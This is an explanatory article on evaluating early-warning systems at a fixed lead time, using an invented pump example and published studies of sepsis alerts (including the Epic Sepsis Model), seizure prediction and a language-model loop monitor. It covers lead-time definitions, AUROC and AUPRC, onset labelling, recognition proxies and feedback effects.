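# Evaluating early-warning systems at a fixed lead time

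## What a warning at a fixed lead time is

An early-warning system monitors a stream of measurements and raises an alarm when a harmful event is likely to begin soon. The event may be a patient's collapse, a seizure, ice on a road or the breakdown of a machine. Many recent systems use a machine-learning model, trained on past records, to turn the latest measurements into a score, and raise the alarm when the score reaches a threshold. The lead time is the time between the alarm and the event.

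People want lead time so that they can act. The glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction defines an early warning system as one that includes monitoring, forecasting, communication and preparedness, and that lets people take "timely action" before the hazard arrives.

How early a warning must come depends on the planned response. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026) deals with tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines that hold hot plasma in a magnetic field for fusion research. The plasma sometimes collapses, which physicists call a disruption. Triggering the equipment that limits the damage takes very little time, but winding the plasma down in a controlled way takes much longer, so an alarm can come in time to limit the damage but too late for a controlled shutdown. The paper compares its models at a deadline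 of 40 milliseconds. People in the first weeks of giving up alcohol may need far more notice, for example to book a therapist or rearrange their work. *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance* (Wyant, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) builds models intended to give them that time.

Evaluating a system at a fixed lead time means choosing that lead time in advance, based on how long the response takes, and giving credit only to warnings that leave at least that much time.

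### One pump on one timeline

Suppose that a pump sends in a set of sensor readings once an hour. The repair crew needs six hours' notice to bring a spare and move the load across. At hour 100 the pump fails. (The pump is invented, but real studies have the same shape on a faster clock. In *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning* (2025), the models read the last 60 or 120 minutes of sensor data and predict the pump's state 5, 15 or 30 minutes ahead.)

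The *event* is the failure, and its *onset* o is the time step at which it begins, here o = 100. The *prediction time* t is the step at which the model issues a score, using only data available by then. The model uses only the pump's readings from a *look-back window* of the latest L = 24 steps, which at hour 94 covers hours 71 to 94. The *required lead* h is the smallest number of steps before onset at which a warning still helps, here h = 6.

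One more quantity is needed, because a warning that the pump will fail "some time after six hours from now" is nearly always true of pumps. The *warning window* W is the number of steps, starting h steps after the prediction, in which the event must begin for the warning to be right. With W = 4, a warning at time t amounts to the claim that the pump will fail at hour t+6, t+7, t+8 or t+9. In symbols, the warning is right if

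t + h ≤ o ≤ t + h + W − 1.

For a failure at hour 100 that holds at exactly four prediction times, hours 91 to 94.

The *achieved lead* is the onset time minus the alarm time. It varies from alarm to alarm, while the required lead is fixed. A negative achieved lead means that the alarm came after the failure had begun. The hours from 95 to 99 are the *too-late zone*, when the pump is still running but the crew can no longer get there in time.

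| Hour of the alarm | Achieved lead | What the crew gets |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or earlier | 10 hours or more | notice of a failure that does not come in the hours given |
| 91 to 94 | 9 to 6 hours | a correct warning with time to act |
| 95 to 99 | 5 hours to 1 hour | a warning too late to use |
| 100 or later | zero or negative | news of a failure already under way |

A model's forecast horizon is easy to confuse with its lead time. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) defines the horizon as the stretch of future time in which ice may form, and the lead time as the gap between the first valid alert and the actual icing. A model with a nine-hour horizon may give its first valid alert only one hour before icing.

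Names for these intervals differ between fields, which makes results hard to compare. *Analysis of key flavors of event-driven predictive maintenance* (2021) describes a method, devised for cash machines, that leaves a "buffer window" between the data the model uses and the period it predicts, because a failure that comes right after the prediction cannot practically be prevented. *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021) calls that gap the lead window and the period after it the prediction window. But *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* (Muralitharan, Nelson and colleagues, 2021), a review of 24 hospital studies, uses "prediction window" for how far ahead the model predicts. Seizure researchers speak of a prediction horizon followed by an occurrence period, as *Automated algorithms for seizure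 forecast* explains. So "a prediction window of four hours" may mean four hours' notice, or a four-hour period in which the event could happen, possibly with no notice.

### Classifying, detecting and warning

Three different tasks are called prediction. *Classification* determines from a finished record whether an event, such as a pump failure, occurred. *Detection* raises an alarm once the event is under way. *Early warning* raises an alarm before the event begins, so it is the only one of the three that lets anyone prevent the event.

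De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that a monitor can score almost perfectly on classification and still give no early warning. They study language models that fall into a loop and repeat themselves until they reach a length limit. One monitor they test is a simple rule that fires only on the last token (a word or piece of a word) of a response that has reached the limit. On one model, this rule scored 0.999 out of 1 on AUROC, a standard measure of classification explained below, but it gave early warning of none of the 116 loops. Its median alarm came 3,276 tokens after the loop had begun. The AUROC was calculated from the monitor's highest score anywhere in each response, regardless of where that score occurred.

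De Negri and colleagues set no minimum lead time, so they count an alarm one token before onset as an early warning. In the pump example, this would be h = 1. This is reasonable where software can stop the text at once, but it would be too short for the crew.

When events last, detection can be mistaken for warning in a subtler way. Suppose the pump is out of service from hour 100 to hour 119, and a "model" simply repeats the state of the previous hour. Over 200 hours it is wrong only twice, at hour 100, when the pump stops, and at hour 120, when it restarts. It is 99% accurate but predicts neither change. Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series*, raise this worry about models that classify each day in a vineyard as risky or not, since risky days come in runs. They instead predict whether a *new*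 episode will begin within the next three to seven days, because that is what a grower needs to know. When they compared the two approaches, neither was consistently better, but the test year had only eight episodes, probably too few for a decisive comparison.

### "In about six hours" and "within the next nine"

A genuine warning can mean either that the event will begin about h steps from now or that it will begin at some point in the next H steps, where H is the horizon. Lauritsen and colleagues list "in exactly 12 h", "within 8–12 h" and "within the next 12 h" as separate questions a doctor might ask a model about the same patient.

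In the pump example, a model's score depends heavily on how the claim is worded. The claim "the pump will fail within the next nine hours" is true at nine prediction times, hours 91 to 99, and the last five are in the too-late zone. A model that detects trouble only from hour 95 onwards is therefore right at five of the nine, or 56%, which looks respectable for a hard problem. The fixed-lead claim is true only at hours 91 to 94, so the same model is right at none of them.

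The "within H" question is useful in some settings, and a nurse deciding whom to check on may want it answered. It is also a sensible training target. Koshizuka and Yaguchi train some of their models to estimate the risk of a disruption within H, then test how well the scores separate the plasmas that will disrupt from the others, using only data from before the 40-millisecond deadline. The designer can choose the training horizon, but whoever has to act on the warning sets the test deadline.

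### Counting right and wrong scores

In an example with 1,000 hourly scores from several pumps, a warning would have been right in 20 of those hours. These are the positive hours, and their share, 2%, is the *base rate*. The model flags 64 hours, 15 of them positive. Its *recall*, the share of positive hours that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are right, is 15 out of 64, or 23%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of negative hours that it flags, is 49 out of 980, or 5%.

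At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a pump with 24 scores a day gets about 1.2 wrongly flagged hours every day. Flagged hours are not yet alarms, since several in a row may reach the crew as one message. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If only 4 hours in 1,000 were positive, the same recall and false-alarm rate would yield 3 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones, and precision would fall below 6%.

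All these figures depend on the threshold. Two common measures do without one.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose two positive hours score 0.9 and 0.5, and five negative hours score 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive hour scores higher in nine of the ten possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.9. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

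*AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average of the precision at each positive case as the threshold is lowered. Here precision is 1/1 when the threshold reaches the higher-scoring positive hour and 2/3 when it reaches the lower one, so the average is 0.83. If we make failures rarer by replacing each negative hour with ten copies, AUROC stays at 0.9 but AUPRC drops to 0.58, because ten false flags now score above the lower positive hour.

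A starker, real example is a cardiac arrest prediction model listed by Muralitharan and colleagues. It had an AUROC of 0.85 but an AUPRC of 0.044, and 0.8% of the patients had a cardiac arrest.

Koshizuka and Yaguchi prefer AUPRC when events are rare, and this view is widespread. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is a bad reason to prefer it. They prove that AUROC counts every false positive equally, while AUPRC counts a false positive more heavily the less often the model gives scores that high. They argue that the choice should therefore depend on which mistakes do the most harm, not on how rare the events are. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, go further. They object that AUPRC mixes the quality of the ranking with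 the base rate and leaves out the correctly unflagged cases, and they recommend AUROC together with a measure of practical benefit. There is still a case for AUPRC with a pump alarm, since false positives near the top of the ranking are the ones that send a crew out for nothing. But an AUPRC can't be interpreted without its base rate, and two AUPRCs are comparable only if their base rates match.

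Neither measure means much without a stated lead time. Muralitharan and colleagues cite a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with an AUROC of 0.88 at onset and 0.74 four hours earlier. The pump models mentioned above missed more warnings at 30 minutes than at shorter horizons, though a longer look-back window helped. Performance sometimes falls less steeply. Every hour, Wyant and colleagues predicted a return to drinking within a 24-hour window that began immediately, or one day, three days, one week or two weeks later. AUROC stayed between 0.85 and 0.89, falling only modestly as the lead time grew. This is probably because some predictors of a return to drinking, such as past use and confidence in staying sober, change slowly. Predictors of a seizure or a failing bearing may change faster.

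### Where time can go wrong

Lauritsen and colleagues framed the same hospital records in several ways. In one framing, the model scored each sepsis patient exactly 12 hours before onset and each patient without sepsis at a random moment. In another, it made a prediction every six hours about the next 12 hours. An algorithm called extra trees reached an AUROC of 0.906 in the exact-12-hour framing and 0.566 in the rolling one, while XGBoost, another method built on decision trees, scored 0.777 and 0.756. The extra trees result is a little suspicious because longer notice should make prediction harder. Lauritsen and colleagues do not take the high score as a sign of a better model. Nobody on a ward knows that it is now 12 hours before onset, so the exact-12-hour framing depends on information from the future.

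Timing errors can enter an evaluation in five places, and they tend to make the model look better than it is. The *onset* may be misdated. If a pump fails at hour 100 but the log records the failure at hour 103, when somebody wrote it down, an alarm at hour 100 is credited with three hours of lead time that it did not give. The *labels*, which mark the hours when a warning would have been right, may include hours 95 to 99 and so reward alarms that come too late for the crew to use. The *comparison cases* may be unfair. A healthy pump has no failure to count back from, so the tester must choose which of its hours to use, and if the chosen hours all come from pumps just out of the workshop, a model can do well by telling new pumps from old. The *inputs* may include a reading taken at hour 93 that did not reach the database until hour 96, so that a test at hour 94 uses a number nobody had yet.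 The *split* between training and test data may ignore time order. If hours are assigned at random, hour 93 may land in training and hour 94 in the test, although their predictions share 23 of their 24 readings.

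## Deciding what counts as the event and when it began

If a pump's motor stops dead at hour 100, the onset is clear, but many pumps fail slowly. A bearing wears, the flow drops, an operator notices, and the shutdown comes some hours later. Whoever tests the early-warning system has to pick one of these moments as the onset and measure every achieved lead time back from it.

### Rules, annotators and reactions

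A tester can define the onset with a rule, such as "flow below 80% of normal for one hour", so that anyone who applies it to the same record gets the same answer. A rule may put the onset too late, though. This one is met only after an hour of low flow, so the onset will be an hour late unless the tester dates the failure back to the start of that hour.

An annotator, usually an expert, can instead read through each record and mark where the trouble began. In a faulty answer from a language model, this would be the word where the fault starts. This method handles unusual cases better, but experts disagree, and an expert who knows how the record ends may find signs of trouble that nobody could have recognized at the time.

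The easiest method is to date the event from the first recorded response to it, such as a repair ticket or a first dose of antibiotics, because factories and hospitals already time-stamp these. *Machine Learning Models for Analysis of Vital Signs Dynamics* (2019) describes a model that predicts the onset of sepsis four hours ahead, with onset defined as the physician's decision to start antibiotics. Under this definition, a prediction is useful only if it comes before the doctor's decision, which is an advantage. But the definition also counts patients who were treated needlessly and leaves out those whose sepsis doctors missed.

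Definitions of sepsis mix these methods. Under Sepsis-3, an international definition that many researchers use, a patient has sepsis when they have a suspected infection and failing organs. Hospital records rarely state when a doctor began to suspect an infection, so researchers infer it from an order for a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) together with antibiotics at about the same time. Whether a patient is counted as having sepsis therefore depends partly on what the staff did. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, acknowledge that this method leaves out any patient with sepsis whom nobody treated.

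The culture, the antibiotics and the organ failure also happen at different times, and researchers differ on which marks the onset. Wong and colleagues use the time the patient first met the criteria. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, also call their outcome Sepsis-3 but use the time of the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first.

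### What a late onset does to the lead

Let o be the true onset and a the time of the alarm, so that the achieved lead is o − a. If the tester places the onset d steps late, at o + d, the lead becomes

(o + d) − a = (o − a) + d.

If a log records every failure d hours late, every measured lead time grows by d hours, whether the model is good or bad. For example, if five pumps fail at hour 100 but the log puts the failures at hour 103 because that is when someone wrote them down, each measured lead time is 3 hours too long.

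| Hour of the alarm | True lead | Lead according to the log |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| 94 | 6 hours | 9 hours |
| 96 | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| 99 | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| 102 | −2 hours | 1 hour |

The crew needs six hours of warning. Only two of the five alarms come that early, but three appear to when lead time is measured from the logged onset instead of the true one. The median lead rises from four hours to seven, which is more than the crew needs. The alarm at hour 102 came two hours after the pump failed, so it was a detection, but it counts as a warning under the logged onset. The same happens to any alarm that comes less than d steps after the true onset, where d is the delay before the onset is logged.

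An error in the onset time also shifts the labels. With a required lead of six hours and a four-hour warning window, a warning for an onset at hour 100 is correct at hours 91 to 94. If the tester puts the onset at hour 103, hours 94 to 97 are labeled correct instead, though the last three are too late. A model trained on such labels learns to raise its alarm too late, and it will score well when tested on the same labels.

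A known, constant logging delay is easy to correct. Real delays usually vary, since a failure at three in the morning may not be logged until the day shift arrives. The measured average lead time is then too long by the average delay, and each individual lead time is off by an unknown amount. A tester can check for this by moving the recorded onsets earlier by a plausible delay and recounting the timely alarms. If most of them no longer qualify, they had counted as timely only because the events were logged late.

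Dutta and colleagues did something similar with real patients. They ran a sepsis model during 198,494 hospital visits in one Massachusetts health system, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. Then they dated the onset of sepsis under three established definitions.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | Median lead | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health surveillance) | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 1.4 hours | 0.85 |
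| Sepsis-3 (research) | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 (hospital quality reporting) | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 4.5 hours | 0.94 |

The model was the same throughout, and the later the definition placed the onset, the longer the lead time looked. This isn't a clean experiment, because each definition also picks out different patients. Still, the apparent lead time is three times as long in the bottom row as in the top one.

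A definition can also put the onset well after treatment should start. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians at three medical centers written descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would begin antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). If the same were true of the Massachusetts patients, an alarm with the median lead of 3.4 hours would come more than three hours after clinicians wanted to start treatment.

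The exact figure should be treated with some caution, because the survey used only eight cases and a clinician reading a tidy summary probably spots sepsis sooner than one looking after a full ward. But even a gap half that size would matter, so a hospital that measures lead time from the Sepsis-3 onset should probably require several hours more than the response takes.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

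The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the hospital records software company Epic Systems, is one of the most widely used sepsis warnings in the United States. Its first version is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the patient's record, including the antibiotics the patient has received, and turns them into a score from 0 to 100.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used the scores this model produced every 20 minutes at the University of Michigan's hospital between October 2018 and December 2020. The patient had sepsis in 3,766 (4.9%) of the 77,582 hospitalizations. They counted sepsis as beginning when the patient met criteria drawn from two US government definitions. They also looked up when staff first ordered any of four things that doctors order when they suspect sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous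 fluids, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, which can build up in the blood of very ill patients. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

For each hospitalization, Kamran and colleagues took the model's highest score up to each of three cut-off times. The precision and recall below are for the hospital's own alert threshold, a score of 6.

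| Scores counted | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The top row includes scores from after the onset, so it measures detection as much as warning. In the bottom row, the AUROC is slightly worse than guessing and the precision equals the base rate, which means a patient with an alert was no more likely to develop sepsis than the average patient.

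When Kamran and colleagues used only one kind of order as the cut-off, AUROC was 0.61 before fluids and 0.53 before blood cultures, which doctors tend to order when their suspicion is already strong.

One objection to an early cut-off is that it gives the model less data. The records of sepsis patients held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first of the four orders, against 79 when the patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore sorted the patients into five groups by the number of orders on record when treatment began. In every group the model did worse before the first sign of treatment than before the criteria, though the gap was smaller when the records contained more orders. They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without the doctors' orders. Moving the cut-off back to the first order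 lowered this model's performance from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09, compared with a loss of 0.15 for the Epic model.

More than half of the drop may therefore come from the greater difficulty of early prediction and have little to do with doctors' orders. The remaining 0.06 is consistent with the suspicion that the Epic model relied on what doctors had already done, but the split is rough because nursing scores can also reflect the staff's worries. There may also be a bias against both models, because the highest score from a long stay tends to exceed the highest from a few hours. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, whereas the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours. This bias might explain how a model can fall below 0.5, but it does not make the model a useful early warning at this hospital, where it flagged one sepsis patient in five before staff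 had reacted.

Epic's choice of event may have hidden the weakness. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported with the 0.63 that outside researchers found in an earlier Michigan study. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, those researchers used diagnostic criteria, while Epic had defined sepsis by treatment and care. Differences between hospitals probably explain some of the gap. But if the event is defined partly by doctors treating a patient for sepsis, and the inputs include whether doctors gave antibiotics, a model can score well by detecting treatment that has already begun.

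An Epic spokesperson responded to the Michigan study in Becker's, a trade publication for hospital managers. The spokesperson said other organizations had studied the same model with different workflows and found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis, and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner without more antibiotic use. These results are compatible with the Michigan figures, because an alert that comes after a doctor already suspects sepsis could still speed up treatment. But the evidence for the mortality figure is weak. It matches the result of a before-and-after study that Dutta and colleagues criticize for identifying sepsis patients through billing codes. Staff watching for sepsis may record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if no lives are saved. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

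### The updated model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which instead adds together many small decision trees. Each hospital tunes it on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, 7,401 of them with sepsis. They measured performance up to the Sepsis-3 onset, then again with the onset moved back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture if that order came earlier.

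| Health system | AUROC, Sepsis-3 onset | AUROC, first order | Median lead, Sepsis-3 onset | Median lead, first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

The new version's AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so it does not show the sharp drop that Kamran and colleagues found in the old version. Their finding still matters because, according to Epic, more than 100 organizations were still using the old version in August 2025.

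The lead times are less reassuring than the AUROCs. In Oregon the AUROC fell by 0.03, but the median lead time fell by two thirds, and for a quarter of the correctly flagged patients the model had no lead over the staff. A model can still rank patients well when most of its apparent lead time is the gap between the staff's first reaction and the recorded onset.

The new test is also easier to pass than the old one in some ways. Sepsis-3 already uses culture and antibiotic orders to define onset, so moving the onset back to the first of these orders may not move it far. In Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues tested the same version of the model under Sepsis-3 and found no drop in performance when they kept only scores from before the first culture or the first antibiotics, as one would expect if that order already set the onset. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate order,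 AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38 with the lactate cut-off, so the cut-off probably also changed which visits were compared.

Wong and colleagues also left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores that early. This removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases at the four systems. Those patients got no usable warning, and the AUROC excludes them.

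### When the model reads the staff's suspicion

Yang and colleagues call an order like the ones above a *recognition proxy*, meaning a recorded act that shows that people already suspected the event. They split the notice that a model gives before the recorded event into two parts:

lead before the event = lead before recognition + time from recognition to the event.

Suppose an operator hears a pump rattle at hour 90 and orders a vibration test. A model that takes the order as input raises an alarm at hour 91, and the pump fails at hour 100. The lead is nine hours before the event but minus one hour before recognition, and the ten-hour difference is the time between the operator's suspicion and the failure. If every rattle the operator hears ends in a failure and every failure starts with such a rattle, this model has an AUROC of 1.

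A check for temporal leakage, the use of information that was not yet available, would find no problem in this example. The onset is right, the alarm precedes it by more than the required lead, and the test order was in the database when the model read it. Yet the operator learned nothing from the alarm. Yang and colleagues prove the general point with a similar construction, in which prediction is perfect and the lead is arbitrarily long, but every alarm comes after recognition.

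Such a model may be useful, for instance for passing the operator's worry on to a crew that had not heard about it. It will fail where no operator is near enough to hear the rattle. In a hospital, it will fail on the understaffed ward where nobody has yet thought of sepsis, which is where a warning would do the most good.

The result of the test depends on which act the tester uses as a proxy for the doctor's first suspicion. Notes that mention a suspicion are the most direct evidence, but doctors write them late or not at all. Test orders have clear timestamps, though some are routine and don't reflect any suspicion. Treatment usually comes later, and a diagnostic code may follow days afterwards. A late proxy makes the model look better than it is, and an early one that includes routine tests makes it look worse. At Michigan, lactate was the first of the four orders in 47.1% of cases. If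 many of those tests were routine, the AUROC of 0.47 is too low, and the figures for single kinds of order, between 0.53 and 0.61, may be more accurate. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the proxy in advance, repeating the analysis with other plausible ones, and reporting what happened to patients who had none. These steps still don't establish when a doctor first became suspicious.

Sometimes nobody can fix the onset to the hour. Yang and colleagues propose that experts review each record at set times, seeing only what was available at each, and judge whether the trouble was recognizable yet. If it was not recognizable at 06:00 but was at 12:00, the onset lies somewhere between. An alarm at 05:00 came before the onset, with a lead of more than one hour and at most seven. An alarm at 09:00 may have come before or after it, and the tester should report that alarm as undecided. An alarm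 at 14:00 came after the onset, but if the staff gave their first order at 17:00, the alarm still came three hours before they acted. To be safe, the tester can measure every lead from 06:00, since an alarm early enough for that time is early enough for any later onset. De Negri and colleagues cite a similar clinical proposal, which sorts alarms by whether they came before, around or after an independently set onset.

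The experts must not know how each case ended, so Yang and colleagues propose mixing in patients who recovered without complications and locking each judgment before revealing the next part of the record. This method takes a lot of expert time, and they present no data on it. It dates onset to the moment when the evidence was sufficient, which may be long after the disease began.

### When a warning prevents its own event

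Once people act on warnings, the records change. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Clinicians see a high score and give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not become dangerously low. The case is recorded as a high score followed by no event, so it counts as a false alarm.

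Treatment that prevents the predicted event can greatly lower a model's measured performance. Suppose that 50 patients in 1,000 would collapse if nobody intervened, and that a model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. Its precision is 40% and its recall 80%. If the staff treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 40 collapses, 20 collapses remain among the flagged patients and 10 among the rest. Precision drops to 20% and recall to 67%, although the model has not changed. A hospital that took these figures at face value might switch off a useful model. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect on a published hospital model. In their simulation, some flagged patients received an extra treatment that prevented some of the recorded events, and AUROC and AUPRC fell as treatment became more frequent and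 more effective.

Acting on predictions can also make a model look better than it is. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, doctors withhold ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. A model predicts 9% survival for certain transplant patients, so they do not get ECMO, and they die. The next version, trained on those deaths, predicts 0% survival for such patients.

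Alerts can distort sepsis labels in both directions. An alert may lead to early treatment that prevents organ failure, which removes a positive label. It may also prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which count towards the Sepsis-3 criteria and so can add a positive label. Wong and colleagues, whose four health systems were all using live alerts, acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures. They point out that sepsis rates stayed level after the new version was introduced and that the old version had already been sending alerts. This is some reassurance, but rates would also stay level if the added and removed cases roughly cancelled out.

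The cleanest remedy is to run the model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, before anyone can act on its alerts. Wong and colleagues could not, because their hospitals already depended on the alerts for care. Withholding scores from a random group of patients would work later on, but Ansari and colleagues note that this raises an ethical objection once the tool has become part of standard care. They suggest estimating how many events the alerts prevented and adding them back to restore the lost precision. In the example above, adding back 20 prevented collapses among 100 flagged patients raises precision from 20% to 40%. The estimate requires knowing how well the treatment works and assuming that treated and untreated patients have no unrecorded differences, which no one can test. If the model influences care only through its alerts, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, 890 of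 900 here, is the same with or without the warnings and needs no correction.

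## Labelling each prediction for the required lead

With an onset for every event, the tester can go through the record and give each prediction time t the label 1 if it meets the condition for a right warning,

t + h ≤ o ≤ t + h + W − 1,

and 0 if it does not. Solved for t, the condition gives the positive steps directly: they run from o − h − W + 1 to o − h. For the pump that fails at hour 100 (h = 6, W = 4), these are hours 91 to 94.

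| Prediction time | Hours in which the failure must begin | Where hour 100 falls | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 96 to 99 | after the window | 0 |
| 91 | 97 to 100 | inside | 1 |
| 94 | 100 to 103 | inside | 1 |
| 95 | 101 to 104 | before the window | none (too late) |
| 99 | 105 to 108 | before the window | none (too late) |
| 100 onwards | – | the failure has begun | none (removed) |

A program that applies only the inequality labels both hour 90 and hour 95 as 0, even though a warning at hour 90 would be one hour early and one at hour 95 would be too late. The tester has to decide how to handle each kind of hour.

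Every hour in the record of a pump that never fails is labelled negative. A tester who wants only one comparison hour from that record must choose a stand-in failure onset and count back from it by the required lead.

### Hours that the formula does not settle

Suppose a model raises its alarm at hour 91 and keeps it on until the pump fails, as the crew wants. If the tester counts the too-late zone, hours 95 to 99, as negative, only four of the model's nine flags are right and its precision is 44%. If the tester drops those hours, precision is 100%. Counting them as negative does more harm in training, because signs of failure are usually strongest in the last few hours and the model learns to treat them as evidence against a failure. Lopes, Leal and colleagues (2023), in *Removing artefacts and periodically retraining improve performance of neural network-based seizure prediction*, avoid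 this by discarding the last ten minutes before each seizure from their training data, which are electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity) of 41 people with epilepsy.

Dropping the too-late hours from the test hides late alarms, such as a first alarm at hour 97 that sends the crew out in vain. Maiwald, Winterhalder and colleagues (2004), in *Comparison of three nonlinear seizure prediction methods*, use a stricter rule that counts such an alarm as both a false alarm, because no event began in the period it pointed to, and a missed event. This makes sense if a late alarm is as bad as a groundless one. For the pump, a reasonable compromise is to drop hours 95 to 99 from training and from the precision figure, and to report separately how many failures had their first alarm in those hours.

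Hour 90 is harder to label, because a warning one hour early should hardly count as false. Some researchers leave a wide buffer of unlabeled time before the positive steps. Upadhyay, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Seamless integration for enhanced seizure prediction using HybridConvMobileNet on Typhoon HIL*, do not label the period from 4 hours to 35 minutes before a seizure. *EEG-based Epileptic Prediction via a Two-stage Channel-aware Set Transformer Network* (2025) argues that a model trained this way gives ambiguous output during those hours and is likely to raise alarms up to four hours before a seizure.

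The objection is strong where the test also leaves out the buffer. Upadhyay and colleagues write that during real-time streaming these stretches pass through the system without classification. That is possible only in a replayed recording, where the time of the seizure is already known. A device on a patient's head cannot tell that a seizure is three hours away, so it will classify those hours like any others, and the patient will get the false alarms. Lopes and colleagues instead label everything more than 40 minutes before the seizure as negative. If a warning at hour 90 is good enough for the crew, the remedy is to widen W rather than leave hour 90 out.

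### Recovery, repeated events and records that stop

Data from the hours after an event can look like data from the hours before one. In *An end-to-end seizure prediction approach using long short-term memory network*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a network to distinguish EEG from the hour before a seizure from EEG recorded far from any seizure. They then ran it on the hours after seizures, which were not in its training data. In the seven patients with enough data, the network classified most of the first hour after a seizure as pre-seizure. In four patients, it still classified more than 70% of the samples from the third hour that way. Adding recovery as a third class reduced false alarms only slightly, from 0.29 to 0.27 an hour.

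Lopes and colleagues discard the first 30 minutes after each seizure onset, which may be too short if Wu's patients are typical. Removing recovery time from the *test* is fair only if nobody relies on the system during that time. Suppose the pump is out of service from hour 100 to hour 119. The test can omit those hours, since a stopped pump needs no monitoring. But if the pump restarts at hour 120 and for half a day vibrates much like a failing one, the crew will receive false alarms, and the test should include them.

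Events that come close together can produce misleading labels. If the pump fails at hour 100 and again at hour 106, a warning at hour 97 is too late for the first failure but on time for the second, because its window covers hours 103 to 106. Labelling hour 97 as 1 would reward a warning about a pump that is about to stop anyway. The usual solution is to merge such events. The *Two-stage Channel-aware Set Transformer* paper merges seizures less than an hour apart. Wu and colleagues instead keep only seizures that come more than an hour after the previous one. Lopes and colleagues require a gap of four and a half hours, which matches the 30 minutes they discard plus the four hours before each seizure that they train on.

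Under the label rule, a failure's positive hours begin nine hours before it (h + W − 1), which sets the pump's minimum gap. After a restart at hour 120, a second failure must begin at hour 129 or later to have all four of its positive hours. Merging failures is reasonable when one warning covers the whole cluster, but if people need a new warning for each failure, merging removes cases that matter to them from the test.

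A record can end before a label's window is complete. Suppose that a healthy pump's record ends at hour 205. The label at hour 200 depends on whether a failure begins between hours 206 and 209, which the record doesn't cover. The last hour with a complete window is 196, so hours 197 to 205 have no label. Many programs label these hours 0, which assumes that the pump kept running.

Dropping these hours is better, but it also assumes that the record ended for reasons unrelated to failure. If the operator took the pump out of service because it had begun to rattle, the dropped hours are among the most informative. Statisticians call such records censored. Lauritsen and colleagues point to survival analysis, which models the time until an event and lets the length of the prediction window vary between records, so that each record counts for as long as it lasted.

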